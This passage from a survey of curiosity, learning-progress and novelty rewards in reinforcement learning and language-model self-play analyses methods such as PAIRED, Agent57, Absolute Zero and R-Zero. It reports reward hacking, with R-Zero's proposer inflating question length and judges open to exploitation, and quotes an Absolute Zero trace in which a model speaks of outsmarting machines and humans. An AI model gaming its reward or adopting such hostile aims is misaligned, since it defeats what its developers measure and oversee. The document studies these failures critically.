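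If the agent really improved on a task, from 50% to 60%, its average absolute progress would measure about 0.15. With windows this short, the agent can barely distinguish that from no improvement. Using four times as many attempts would halve the false signal, but it would require more practice, and the measurement would reflect the agent's ability some time ago.

Signed progress on the coin averages zero, but this stops helping when the agent has many tasks to choose from. If it picks the best of 100 coin tasks, that task will appear to have improved by about 0.4, twice as much as task A. The agent will find no further progress there, but by then another coin task will appear to have improved by chance. Oudeyer and colleagues raised a similar objection to Schmidhuber's comparison of a model before and after a single experience, so they smoothed their errors. Smoothing reduces the problem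 but doesn't remove it, and learning progress still lost some coverage in the noisy car experiment by Hou and colleagues.

### Learnable but trivial tasks

An agent can also make progress on things that are not worth learning. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of a household agent that keeps arranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is learnable, so a learning-progress reward gives the agent no reason to stop. They argue that earlier formulas for novelty or interest fail because agents find easy ways to score well, and that a language model trained on human writing can already provide a usable measure of what people find interesting.

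Their system measures how the success rate on each task has recently changed, counting losses as well as gains. It then shows a language model the tasks the agent does well and asks which of the others are interesting. If the model labels a task boring, the system multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks from the game with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

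| How the system chose tasks | Crafter tasks learned | Interesting Crafter tasks learned, of 15 | BabyAI tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and interestingness | 82 | 14 | 8 |

With the filter, the agent learned more tasks in total, even though the system steered it away from the boring ones. However, the researchers decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and made the boring ones by repeating, combining or rewording those. The test therefore shows that a language model can recognise near-duplicates, which is easier than judging what is worth learning. It also doesn't test the estimation problem, because tasks on which the agent always fails have a success rate of exactly zero in every window, so they never show false progress as the coin does.

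In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, the researchers had GPT-4 propose tasks and write the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The agent again learned more tasks than with either alternative. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second judgement after a task has been written, in which a language model compares it with the most similar tasks in an archive and decides whether it is interestingly different. The reasons given are that judging a task is often easier than inventing a good one, and that the whole archive would not fit into the model's input. In both systems a language model judges what is interesting, and an agent trained against that judge could learn to exploit its weaknesses, as agents did with the formulas it replaced.

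### Tasks that show no progress at first

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a valuable task because early practice produces no visible change. If it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 98% chance that 20 attempts will all fail. The task then looks the same as an impossible one, so the agent will rarely practise it again. Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their robot, which considers only the progress it expects from its next action and so would not go through several dull steps to reach something worth learning.

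Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, try to predict progress on tasks the agent has hardly practised. Their agent is a small language model that acts in a text game. A second copy of the model reads a goal g and estimates the agent's chance of achieving it, C(g), and it trains on the agent's recent successes and failures. The system also keeps older versions of this estimator. Its measure of progress is

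|C_now(g) − C_old(g)|.

When the agent succeeds at growing one plant, the estimates for similar goals change too, even for goals it has never tried. The alternatives are to test every goal regularly, which is impractical with tens of thousands of goals, or to have experts sort the goals into groups.

The game, Little-Zoo, had 25,000 goals, and 80% of them were impossible because a necessary object was missing. Another 16% only involved picking something up, while 0.1% required the agent to grow a carnivore, which takes a long sequence of steps that includes growing plants and herbivores first. After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached a 90% success rate in every category. A method that measured progress separately for each goal, by comparing two windows of attempts as in the coin example, never mastered growing carnivores. Its estimates of the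 success rate on goals the agents had not practised were off by 0.53 on average, compared with 0.11 for MAGELLAN.

The agent still has to reach its first successes by chance. MAGELLAN had no advantage when the researchers replaced all the goals at a point where the agent had mastered picking things up and growing plants but was making no progress elsewhere. The version with expert groups found learnable goals faster, because the experts had grouped all the impossible goals together and the agent could skip them. MAGELLAN explores by picking goals at random, but the probability of doing so falls to 20%, so late in training random selection picks a carnivore goal about once in 5,000 attempts.

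Sharing estimates between goals also spreads mistakes. After training, the estimator wrongly grouped a few carnivore goals with the impossible ones. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled game to open-ended learning in the real world. The game was also deterministic, so it had no random outcomes, such as coin flips.

### Comparing the agent with another agent

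A system can compare an agent's score on a task with someone else's score rather than with the agent's own past scores. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a task and the agent's score. When an agent always fails a task, regret is high if the task is solvable and zero if it is impossible, whereas learning progress cannot distinguish the two cases.

The best possible score is usually unknown, however. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second learner. Their method, PAIRED, trains three agents. The protagonist is the agent the designers want to use, the antagonist attempts the same tasks, and the adversary builds the tasks, for example by placing walls in a maze. The adversary and the antagonist both receive

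regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score,

and the protagonist learns to reduce it. If the adversary walls off the goal, both learners score zero and the adversary earns nothing. It also earns nothing from a maze that both can solve. It does best with mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not, so the mazes should get harder as the protagonist improves. An adversary that simply tried to make the protagonist fail would build impossible mazes.

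Dennis and colleagues prove that the policy with the smallest worst-case regret will succeed on every solvable task if some policy can do so and if success and failure differ clearly enough in reward. The adversary and the two learners reach this policy only if their training settles into an equilibrium in which none of them can gain by changing, and the proof does not ensure that it will. In experiments, agents trained with PAIRED coped better with unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or on mazes designed only to make them fail. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later made the method perform as well as its strongest competitors by adding rewards for varied behaviour and letting agents learn by imitation.

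Chance can distort regret as well. In practice, PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. Suppose each makes four attempts at a task where success depends on a fair coin flip. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16 and the protagonist averages 0.5, so the expected regret is about 0.44, even though they are equally good. Zhang and colleagues warn that regret can favour random tasks over learnable ones.

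Most later methods drop the antagonist. They generate random levels, give each a score that is supposed to approximate regret, and replay the highest-scoring ones. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked what two common scores measure. MaxMC is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus the return it currently expects, averaged over the steps of an attempt. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceed the agent's expectations.

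The researchers had an agent steer a simulated robot around obstacles, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They compared both scores, MaxMC and positive value loss, with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that it also gave high priority to levels the agent had already solved, so the agent did much of its training on levels where it had nothing left to learn.

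Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's expectations are the cause, because a robot that sees only part of its surroundings predicts its own success badly. Under the MaxMC formula, a level that the agent solves every time for a return of 1 still scores 0.3 if the agent expects only 0.7. A level it has never solved has a highest return of 0, so however much the agent could learn there, the level cannot score above zero unless the agent expects a negative return.

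Their alternative is to measure learnability directly. By default, the system tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), and draws half of the next training levels from these and half at random. This beat the existing methods in four environments, though in single-robot navigation the advantage was on the hardest solvable levels and average success was about the same. True regret can also work as a score. When the researchers restricted the choice to solvable levels and scored each by 1 − p, which is close to true regret, the results matched those of their own method. Without that restriction, it did badly because the system kept choosing impossible levels.

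Learnability has since become a common reward for language models that write their own training tasks. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. If a fair coin decides the outcome, the agent's success rate p stays at 0.5 however long it practises, and the task keeps the highest possible learnability score.

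## Adding novelty to the task reward

Most systems that add a novelty bonus to the task reward also give the bonus a weight, so the agent learns from

rₜ = eₜ + λ iₜ,

where the designers choose the weight λ.

### How the weight decides what the agent does

Suppose a robot can take a delivery route that gives 1 in task reward and nothing in novelty, or an unexplored route that gives 3 in novelty and no task reward. If λ is the weight on novelty, the totals are 1 and 3λ, which are equal at λ = 1/3. Raising λ from 0.33 to 0.34 is therefore enough to switch the robot from delivering to exploring.

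Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* that the policy that maximizes the sum of task reward and novelty bonus may not maximize task reward. They built a small map where the agent received a reward of 1 for every step it spent at one spot at the top. Dots appeared at random places along a corridor at the bottom, so the corridor kept looking new. An agent with a bonus from random network distillation did worse than one that received only the task reward, because the corridor distracted it.

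Designers usually find λ by trial and error. Chen and colleagues tried several weights on a few Atari games and found none that helped consistently. A bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved play in *James Bond* but hurt it in *Yars' Revenge*. How hard a game is to explore was also a poor guide to choosing the weight. Researchers regard *James Bond* as easy to explore, yet a high weight worked better there than a low one.

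Even when λ stays fixed, its effect changes during training. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the novelty of the unexplored route is 3/√n on the nth visit. The route is then worth 1.5, 1.06 and 0.87 on its first three visits, so the robot switches to deliveries on the third. Novelty fades faster in places the robot visits often, so a hallway it crosses every day soon has almost no bonus, while a ledge it rarely reaches keeps most of its bonus.

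Normalising the bonus can undo its fading. In random network distillation, Burda and colleagues divide each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which are the discounted sums of future bonuses. They do this because the size of the prediction errors varies greatly between games and between stages of training. If the bonuses and the running estimate both fall to a tenth of their earlier size, the normalised bonuses stay the same. How much of the fading is undone depends on how quickly the larger values from early training lose weight in the estimate.

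Settings other than λ also change the balance. Burda and colleagues give the task reward a weight of 2 and the bonus a weight of 1, which amounts to λ = 0.5. They cap each task reward at 1, however many game points it represents, but leave the bonus uncapped. They also use a discount factor of 0.999 for task reward and 0.99 for novelty, so distant novelty counts for much less than distant task reward. With these settings, the unexplored route beats the delivery route by 3 to 2 if the rewards on both routes arrive immediately. If they arrive 100 steps later, the unexplored route is worth about 1.1 and the delivery route about 1.8. The preference flips at a delay of about 45 steps, with λ unchanged.

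### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agents had collected all the task rewards they could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, they often kept returning to dangerous objects. The agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers call this "dancing with skulls", and they saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

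Their tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are difficult to reach, so the agent may have experienced them less often than safe ones, which would keep the bonus for dangerous situations higher.

A smaller λ wouldn't necessarily stop this. Once the agent expects no more task reward, the only reward left is λ times the remaining novelty, so any positive λ favours pursuing it. The agent may also behave this way partly because its estimate of future task reward stops when the game ends, while its estimate of future novelty continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues chose this design so that the agent would not avoid risky manoeuvres that might lead somewhere new, but it also means that an agent expecting no more task reward has little to lose by dying.

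Burda and colleagues report what they saw, without counts or a controlled comparison. Their report shows that the behaviour occurs, but not how often, how many points agents lose to it or what causes it. To test their explanation, researchers could track the predictor's error near the skull and in safe rooms, or vary λ and measure how long agents stay near the skull. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, treat the behaviour as a version of the noisy-TV problem, in which the bonus has changed which policy is best. The observation doesn't establish this, because an agent that plays with skulls only after collecting every reward it knows may lose no points it could reliably have earned, though it does lose time in which it might have found more.

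In the same game, the bonus was too weak to produce a strategy the agent needed. To finish the first level, the agent must open two doors at the end. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty bonus for saving keys did not make up for this loss, and the agent rarely stumbled on the strategy. A larger λ might help with the keys, but it would give the agent no reason to avoid the skulls.

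### When an added reward is harmless

Designers can add some rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out the condition. The designers assign each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for every move from s to s′ they add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Suppose γ is 1, a hallway has potential 0 and a storeroom has potential 3. Entering the storeroom pays 3 and leaving it costs 3, so the agent gains nothing by walking in and out. Over a run of T steps, all the potentials in between cancel, and the discounted total is

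γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If every run ends in a state with potential 0, the total added reward depends only on where the agent started. Every policy then gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies by task reward doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best unless the designers know more about the environment. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed why this form is safe. A learner that receives these added rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials in its initial value estimates, so the added reward acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

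A novelty bonus usually violates the condition because no later penalty cancels it. If the agent gets a bonus for entering the storeroom and no penalty for leaving, a round trip increases its total reward, which no set of potentials can reproduce when γ is 1. The bonus also depends on the agent's history, since it is smaller on a second visit than on the first, while a potential in the 1999 theorem depends only on the state.

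One fix, from *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), gives the agent bonuses throughout a run and subtracts the accumulated amount on the last step. In two small environments, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. The 2025 paper tested this and several other fixes in *Montezuma's Revenge*, using random network distillation as the bonus.

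| What happens to the bonus | Game score compared with an unmodified bonus |
|---|---|
| The agent repays it all on the last step | Never scored |
| The agent repays each bonus one step later | Lower (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for two versions) |
| It shrinks to zero by halfway through training | Lower, but not quite significantly (p = 0.059) |
| The system gradually starts correcting it wherever it would change the preferred action | Higher (p = 0.038) |

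Repaying the bonus on the last step failed because of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a repayment 999 steps later has to be about 23,000 times as large as the original bonus to cancel it. Penalties this large prevented further learning, but the researchers ran each of the two versions only once.

Shrinking the bonus worked well at first, but scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Dai and colleagues also reduce their bonus over time when training language models, and report a gain. The results may differ because a language model often gets mathematics problems right without a bonus, while an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* can go hundreds of steps without a task reward.

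The successful method keeps separate estimates of the task reward and the novelty that will follow each action. If an action looks worse than the agent's usual behaviour on task reward, the method lowers the bonus if needed to make the action look worse overall too. If the action looks at least as good, the method raises any bonus that would make it look worse overall. Early estimates are poor, so the best version introduces these corrections gradually. It beat the unmodified bonus over 20 runs of each, but only in one game. A variant with half the usual bonus learned faster, which suggests that the usual bonus was too large in that game.

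The proof behind this method assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training settles on a stable policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) likewise claims only that an agent cannot exploit the added reward once it "has converged to an optimal policy", so this claim does not cover what the agent does while it is still learning.

### Switching between exploration settings

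Designers can let the agent try several novelty weights instead of searching for one good one. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes a DeepMind program that trains 32 policies, each with its own novelty weight and discount factor. Policies with a high novelty weight generally discount later rewards more. Before each game, a controller picks one policy. It favours those that have recently earned the most points, gives some preference to those it has tried less, and often picks at random. It uses only the last 160 games because the policies keep changing.

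Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. Its predecessor, which used the 32 policies equally, beat it on 51. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the benchmark on the last game, *Skiing*. The controller's choices support the idea that no fixed weight suits every game. In *Hero* it generally selected a high novelty weight throughout, while in *Gravitar* it shifted from exploration towards collecting points.

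Adjusting the novelty weight accounted for only part of the improvement. Badia and colleagues gave the same kind of controller to an agent without a novelty bonus, so it could adjust only the discount factor, and that agent beat the benchmark on 54 games. They also gave Agent57 separate networks to estimate future task reward and future novelty. Without this separation, performance on ten difficult games fell by more than 20%.

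A small test shows why separate networks help. The researchers placed an agent in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with a coin that gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode when touched. A policy with no novelty weight should go straight to the coin, while one with a high novelty weight does best by visiting every other square and avoiding the coin. With a single network, the policy with no novelty weight performed worse as the researchers increased the novelty bonus, but separate networks made it much more robust to the increase.

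The controller compares its settings only by the points they earn. In a game where every setting scores zero, it has no basis for choosing among them until the agent finds a first reward.

In *LESSON* (Kim, Kim and Sung, 2023), an agent can switch among four behaviours within a game: following the best known route to task reward, acting at random, repeating one random action, and seeking novelty alone. It learns which behaviour to use, and when to stop, from the weighted sum. A separate policy learns from the resulting data on task reward only, so the designers can use a policy that never received a novelty bonus. Punjwani and Goldblum's explorer model provides a similar separation between data collection and the policy the designers want in language-model training.

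Kim and colleagues report that LESSON consistently outperformed the alternatives across 14 small grid tasks and four Atari games. In an empty grid room, it relied first on novelty, then added repeated random actions, and finally mostly followed the known route to the goal. The researchers still had to set the bonus weight for each task, and the values they used on the grid tasks ranged from 0.001 to 1. The agent explored poorly if the weight was too small. If it was too large, the agent kept exploring after it knew how to reach the goal, which delayed learning.

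### Putting task reward first

Chen and colleagues adjust the weight automatically by making task performance a constraint. Their agent should collect as much total reward as possible, but only among policies that earn the maximum task reward. Since nobody knows that maximum in advance, the method trains two policies. One pursues task reward alone, and the other pursues

(1 + α)e + i,

where α is a number that the method adjusts. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and task reward counts for more. If it earns more, α falls and novelty counts for more. In the example with two routes, the robot switches to deliveries once α passes 2, which corresponds to λ falling below 1/3.

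They tested the method on 61 Atari games and estimated how likely one method was to outscore another. An agent with an ordinary bonus from random network distillation had a 0.49 probability of beating one with task reward alone, so adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. The constrained method had a probability of 0.65, and a 0.59 probability of beating a version whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, but in some it fell, which a schedule that only reduces exploration cannot reproduce.

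The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues used a bonus based on an inverse model, and they don't know whether the bonus or the method's settings was the cause. The constraint also compares the agent with its own task-only policy rather than with the best possible one. If neither policy has found any task reward, the constraint doesn't limit the search for novelty.

Even a perfectly enforced constraint protects only what the task reward measures. If several policies earn the maximum task reward, the agent should choose the one with the most novelty, regardless of that policy's other effects. An agent that collects every available point and then plays with skulls would satisfy the constraint. A robot that completes its deliveries and then experiments with the fuse box would also satisfy it, unless its designers had included the fuse box in the task reward.

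## Language models that write their own training tasks

The agents described so far choose among situations that a game, a room or a designer provides. A language model can write its own tasks, such as a short program with a question about it, and then train on its attempts at them. In this form of self-play, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them, and often one network does both under different instructions. The proposer's reward guides what the agent trains on, as a novelty bonus or a learning-progress reward does in a robot, but a flaw in it can affect what the tasks contain as well as which ones the agent practises.

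### How Absolute Zero works

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models without practice problems from people. They supplied one example, a program that returns its input, but note that the system could have started without it. The models had already learned from human text and code, so "zero" refers only to the practice problems.

Every task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing. Suppose a program removes the even numbers from a list and adds up the rest, so the list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 4. There are three types of task:

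- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the list, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and must find an input that fits. The list 1, 3 would be as good an answer as the original.
- In induction, it sees a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and must write a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

A round of training works as follows:

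1. The proposer reads six earlier tasks, with an instruction to write something different, and produces a program and an input. For induction, it receives an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. A code executor, which is ordinary Python, runs the program and records the output as the correct answer. For deduction and abduction it rejects programs that crash, use a banned module or give different outputs in two runs.
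3. The solver attempts the task eight times. The share of correct attempts is its solve rate, r̄.
4. The proposer receives a learnability reward, which is 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise. A proposal that fails the executor's checks gets −1.
5. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a formatting error.
6. The learning algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, and makes the outputs that did better than average more likely. Both roles share one network, so practice in either role changes both.

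Every valid task also goes into the store that supplies examples for later proposals, even if it earned no reward. Early tasks can therefore influence later ones through both the updates and the examples.

### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks not used in training. Each score below is the average of a model's coding and mathematics scores. Qwen and Llama are families of openly available models from Alibaba and Meta, respectively.

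| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of comparable type and size, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. Its average mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though every training task was about code. This is good evidence that self-play with verified answers improves reasoning, at least in models of this size.

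The gains varied. On Llama, training on human-selected mathematics problems worked slightly better, with a score of 20.5. Some benchmarks are also small. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter model's rise from 6.7% to 20% amounts to four more correct answers.

Most of the improvement from self-play came from the solver's practice with verified answers. In a test on the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-play raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solver raised it to 45.4, so rewarding the proposer for well-chosen tasks accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points.

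It is also unclear how much of the improvement is new ability. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models before and after Absolute Zero training, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail on one attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100. Raising the rate to 50% greatly helps a user who asks once but barely helps one who can check 100 answers.

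The trained models did better than the original models with few attempts and worse with many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues infer that training mainly makes the models more reliable at what they could already do. That reliability is still useful to anyone using the model. Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play can't reach solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so in practice the limit applies to solutions so unlikely that the model never produces them during training.

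### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues mention several cases in which the Llama model produced alarming text in its reasoning, which they call the "uh-oh moment". In their main example, the model wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They conclude that self-play still needs human oversight.

One trace shows that the trained model can produce such a sentence, but not that self-play caused it or that the model pursued this aim in its answers. The original Llama might write similar things when asked for difficult puzzles. Researchers could test whether training made a difference by giving the same prompts to the model before and after self-play, collecting thousands of traces from each, and counting the alarming ones without knowing which model wrote them. Including a third model, trained by reinforcement learning on human-written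 problems, would separate the effect of self-play from that of reinforcement learning in general.

The training design gives a reason to make this comparison. The rewards depend on the format, the task and the final answer, so they don't discourage hostile or bizarre reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues also left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The model could therefore have drifted during training, but these choices don't establish that drift produced the sentence.

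### Testing the learnability reward

Zhao and colleagues describe learnability as the improvement they expect from training on a task. Their formula measures something else, namely how often the solver succeeds now. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward over eight attempts is

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸.

The last term accounts for cases where all eight attempts fail and the proposer earns nothing. The table compares this reward with another that Chae and colleagues also tried, 1 − 2|r̄ − 0.5|, which is highest at a solve rate of 50%.

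| Task | True chance of success | Average reward in Absolute Zero | Average reward when 50% is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure guess among eight answers | 12.5% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Hard but learnable | 25% | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Half mastered | 50% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Nearly mastered | 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Under the Absolute Zero reward, a task that requires guessing among eight answers earns slightly more than a task the solver gets right half the time. Once practice raises the solver's success rate on the learnable task to 90%, that task earns 0.10, while the guessing task still earns 0.53. The proposer then has the same incentive as a curious agent in front of a noisy television. A reward that peaks at a 50% success rate ranks the eight-answer guess below the half-mastered task, but it gives the highest reward to guessing a fair coin flip.

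Code verification blocks the simplest version of this trap. A program that rolls a die would need a source of randomness, and the executor bans Python's random-number, date and time modules. It also runs each program twice and checks that the outputs match. Two runs are a weak test by themselves, since a program that flips a coin would pass half the time, and one that behaves differently in 1% of runs would pass about 98% of the time. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save computing power.

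Neither check stops a program that is deterministic but takes too many steps for the solver to work through. Suppose a program repeatedly multiplies and scrambles a large number, then returns the remainder after division by eight. Python always produces the same answer, so the task passes. The solver can't run the code, so it has to work through it in about 8,000 tokens of text. If the calculation is longer than that and the solver finds no shortcut, it can only guess. Zhao and colleagues ban Python's ready-made scrambling functions, but this doesn't help much because a proposer can build one from ordinary arithmetic. The solver might memorise one program's answer, but that wouldn't help it predict the next one's.

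This weakness follows from the formula, but the available evidence suggests that it did little harm. When Chae and colleagues switched Absolute Zero to the reward that targets 50%, accuracy on their validation tests fell by 2%. If guessing tasks had dominated training, the switch should have raised accuracy. They also sampled 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and found that later ones had lower solve rates and drew longer answers from the trained model. The longer answers are a sign of real work, though the lower solve rates alone don't show whether the tasks were demanding or just impossible to guess.

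Researchers could measure the difference directly by setting aside some of the proposer's tasks, training the solver on similar ones and checking whether its solve rate on the reserved tasks rises. This test would matter more with a stronger proposer or a much longer run, because the proposer would have more opportunity to discover programs that nobody can follow.

### When the solver supplies the answers

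R-Zero, a system that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, has no code executor. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, describe how it works, and several of them also helped to create it. R-Zero trains two copies of a model, one to write questions and one to answer them. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. It then earns a reward for answers that match the label. The proposer's reward is

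1 − 2|r̄ − 0.5| − a penalty for repeating questions,

where r̄ is now the share of answers that agree with the majority, whether or not the majority is right.

A majority vote can produce good labels if the solver's mistakes differ from one another. If the solver is right 40% of the time and its other answers are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer will usually win. The vote fails when the solver keeps making the same mistake. If every answer is either correct or the same wrong one, nine independent votes produce a correct label 73% of the time when the solver is right 60% of the time, but only 27% when it is right 40% of the time. Harder questions can therefore make the labels worse even while the solver is improving. The reward makes this worse by favouring questions on which only about half of the answers agree.

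Voting also changes what happens when a question has no discoverable answer. Suppose the proposer asks which side a hidden coin landed on, and five of eight answers say heads. The label becomes "heads", the proposer receives a reward of 0.75, and the solver learns to say heads more often. Eventually all the answers agree and the proposer receives no reward for the question, so it moves on. But the solver has learned to answer confidently when it has no way to know the answer. A benchmark of ordinary mathematics questions is unlikely to reveal this overconfidence.

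R-Zero nevertheless improved its models' average score across nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, from 41.9 to 48.2 for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.9 to 53.7 for one with 8 billion. Yu, Liang and colleagues, using figures from another paper, report that Absolute Zero reached 46.9 and 52.8 with the same models. Absolute Zero's verified answers thus gave it no clear advantage on these tests, perhaps because it trains only on code, while R-Zero can generate questions on any subject.

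The gains soon levelled off, and the questions became less varied. A measure of variety based on distinct pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become much longer and so contained more distinct pairs. A fixed model also got more of the later questions wrong, which Yu, Liang and colleagues attribute mainly to the length of the questions rather than to deeper reasoning. They regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

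Other systems that learn from their own labels also stall. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a position paper, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report results from a method that repeatedly trains a model on answers it labelled itself. The score of a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds improved it little or lowered it. They suspect that errors in the labels accumulate. They also warn that self-play can amplify biases in its starting tasks, and that benchmark scores may not show this at once.

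Essays and research ideas have no answer that a program can check or a vote can determine, so a system would need another model to judge them. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine possible judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. Without written criteria, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, roughly equal to or worse than guessing between two answers. With criteria, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. A solver that trains against such a judge could still learn to exploit its remaining errors, as the R-Zero proposer apparently did with length.

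### Human examples as an anchor

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* addresses this problem by adding a small amount of human data. Its system, R-Few, uses roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples, which is 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 question-and-answer pairs from the web. The proposer receives between zero and five of these examples, chosen at random, before it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions, skipping those that are very easy or very hard for it.

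| Training | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the anchor, the questions got harder while their length and variety stayed stable. The larger model scored 0.7 points higher than General-Reasoner, a model that trained on the whole collection, but that lead depends on one mathematics test, AMC, where it did 7.5 points better. On the other eight tests taken together, it did slightly worse. The smaller model remained well behind.

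The examples also give developers some control over what the model learns from self-play, without having to approve each task. When Yu, Liang and colleagues took the human data from a single subject, the model tended to improve most in that subject and somewhat in related ones, such as mathematics and physics. Choosing a few thousand examples is also much less work than writing a whole training set.

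The way the proposer uses human examples also affects how varied its tasks are. Yu, Mou and colleagues had models generate 1,000 requests under different conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. Without examples, the most varied model produced the equivalent of 12 kinds. A method that drew on the whole collection of 175 human examples produced about 29, more than the 20 in the collection itself. Methods that elaborated on a few examples stayed closer to 20. The estimate does not measure quality, and the researchers did not train a solver on the requests.

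### Writing whole environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play from single questions to complete training environments. The proposer, called the environment designer, writes a program that sets up a situation, responds to each action and awards points. An environment might be a word game with feedback after every guess, or a simulated database that the agent must update with several tools. The same model then practises in these environments.

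The designer also writes a hint for each environment, giving the main insight but not the answer. The agent plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference in average score is an estimate of regret:

regret = average score with the hint − average score without it.

The agent with the hint plays the role of PAIRED's antagonist, so regret is again near zero for environments that are impossible or already mastered. In one audio-tuning task, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35.

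Regret handles luck better than the learnability reward, because a hint can't improve a guess about a fair coin unless it gives away the result. But regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on the agent's success rate without the hint, and a game earns this part in full if the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time. A game that depends on a coin flip could therefore earn 60% of the maximum reward while teaching nothing. Liu and colleagues require each game to have valid syntax and to run properly, but those requirements don't exclude games of luck.

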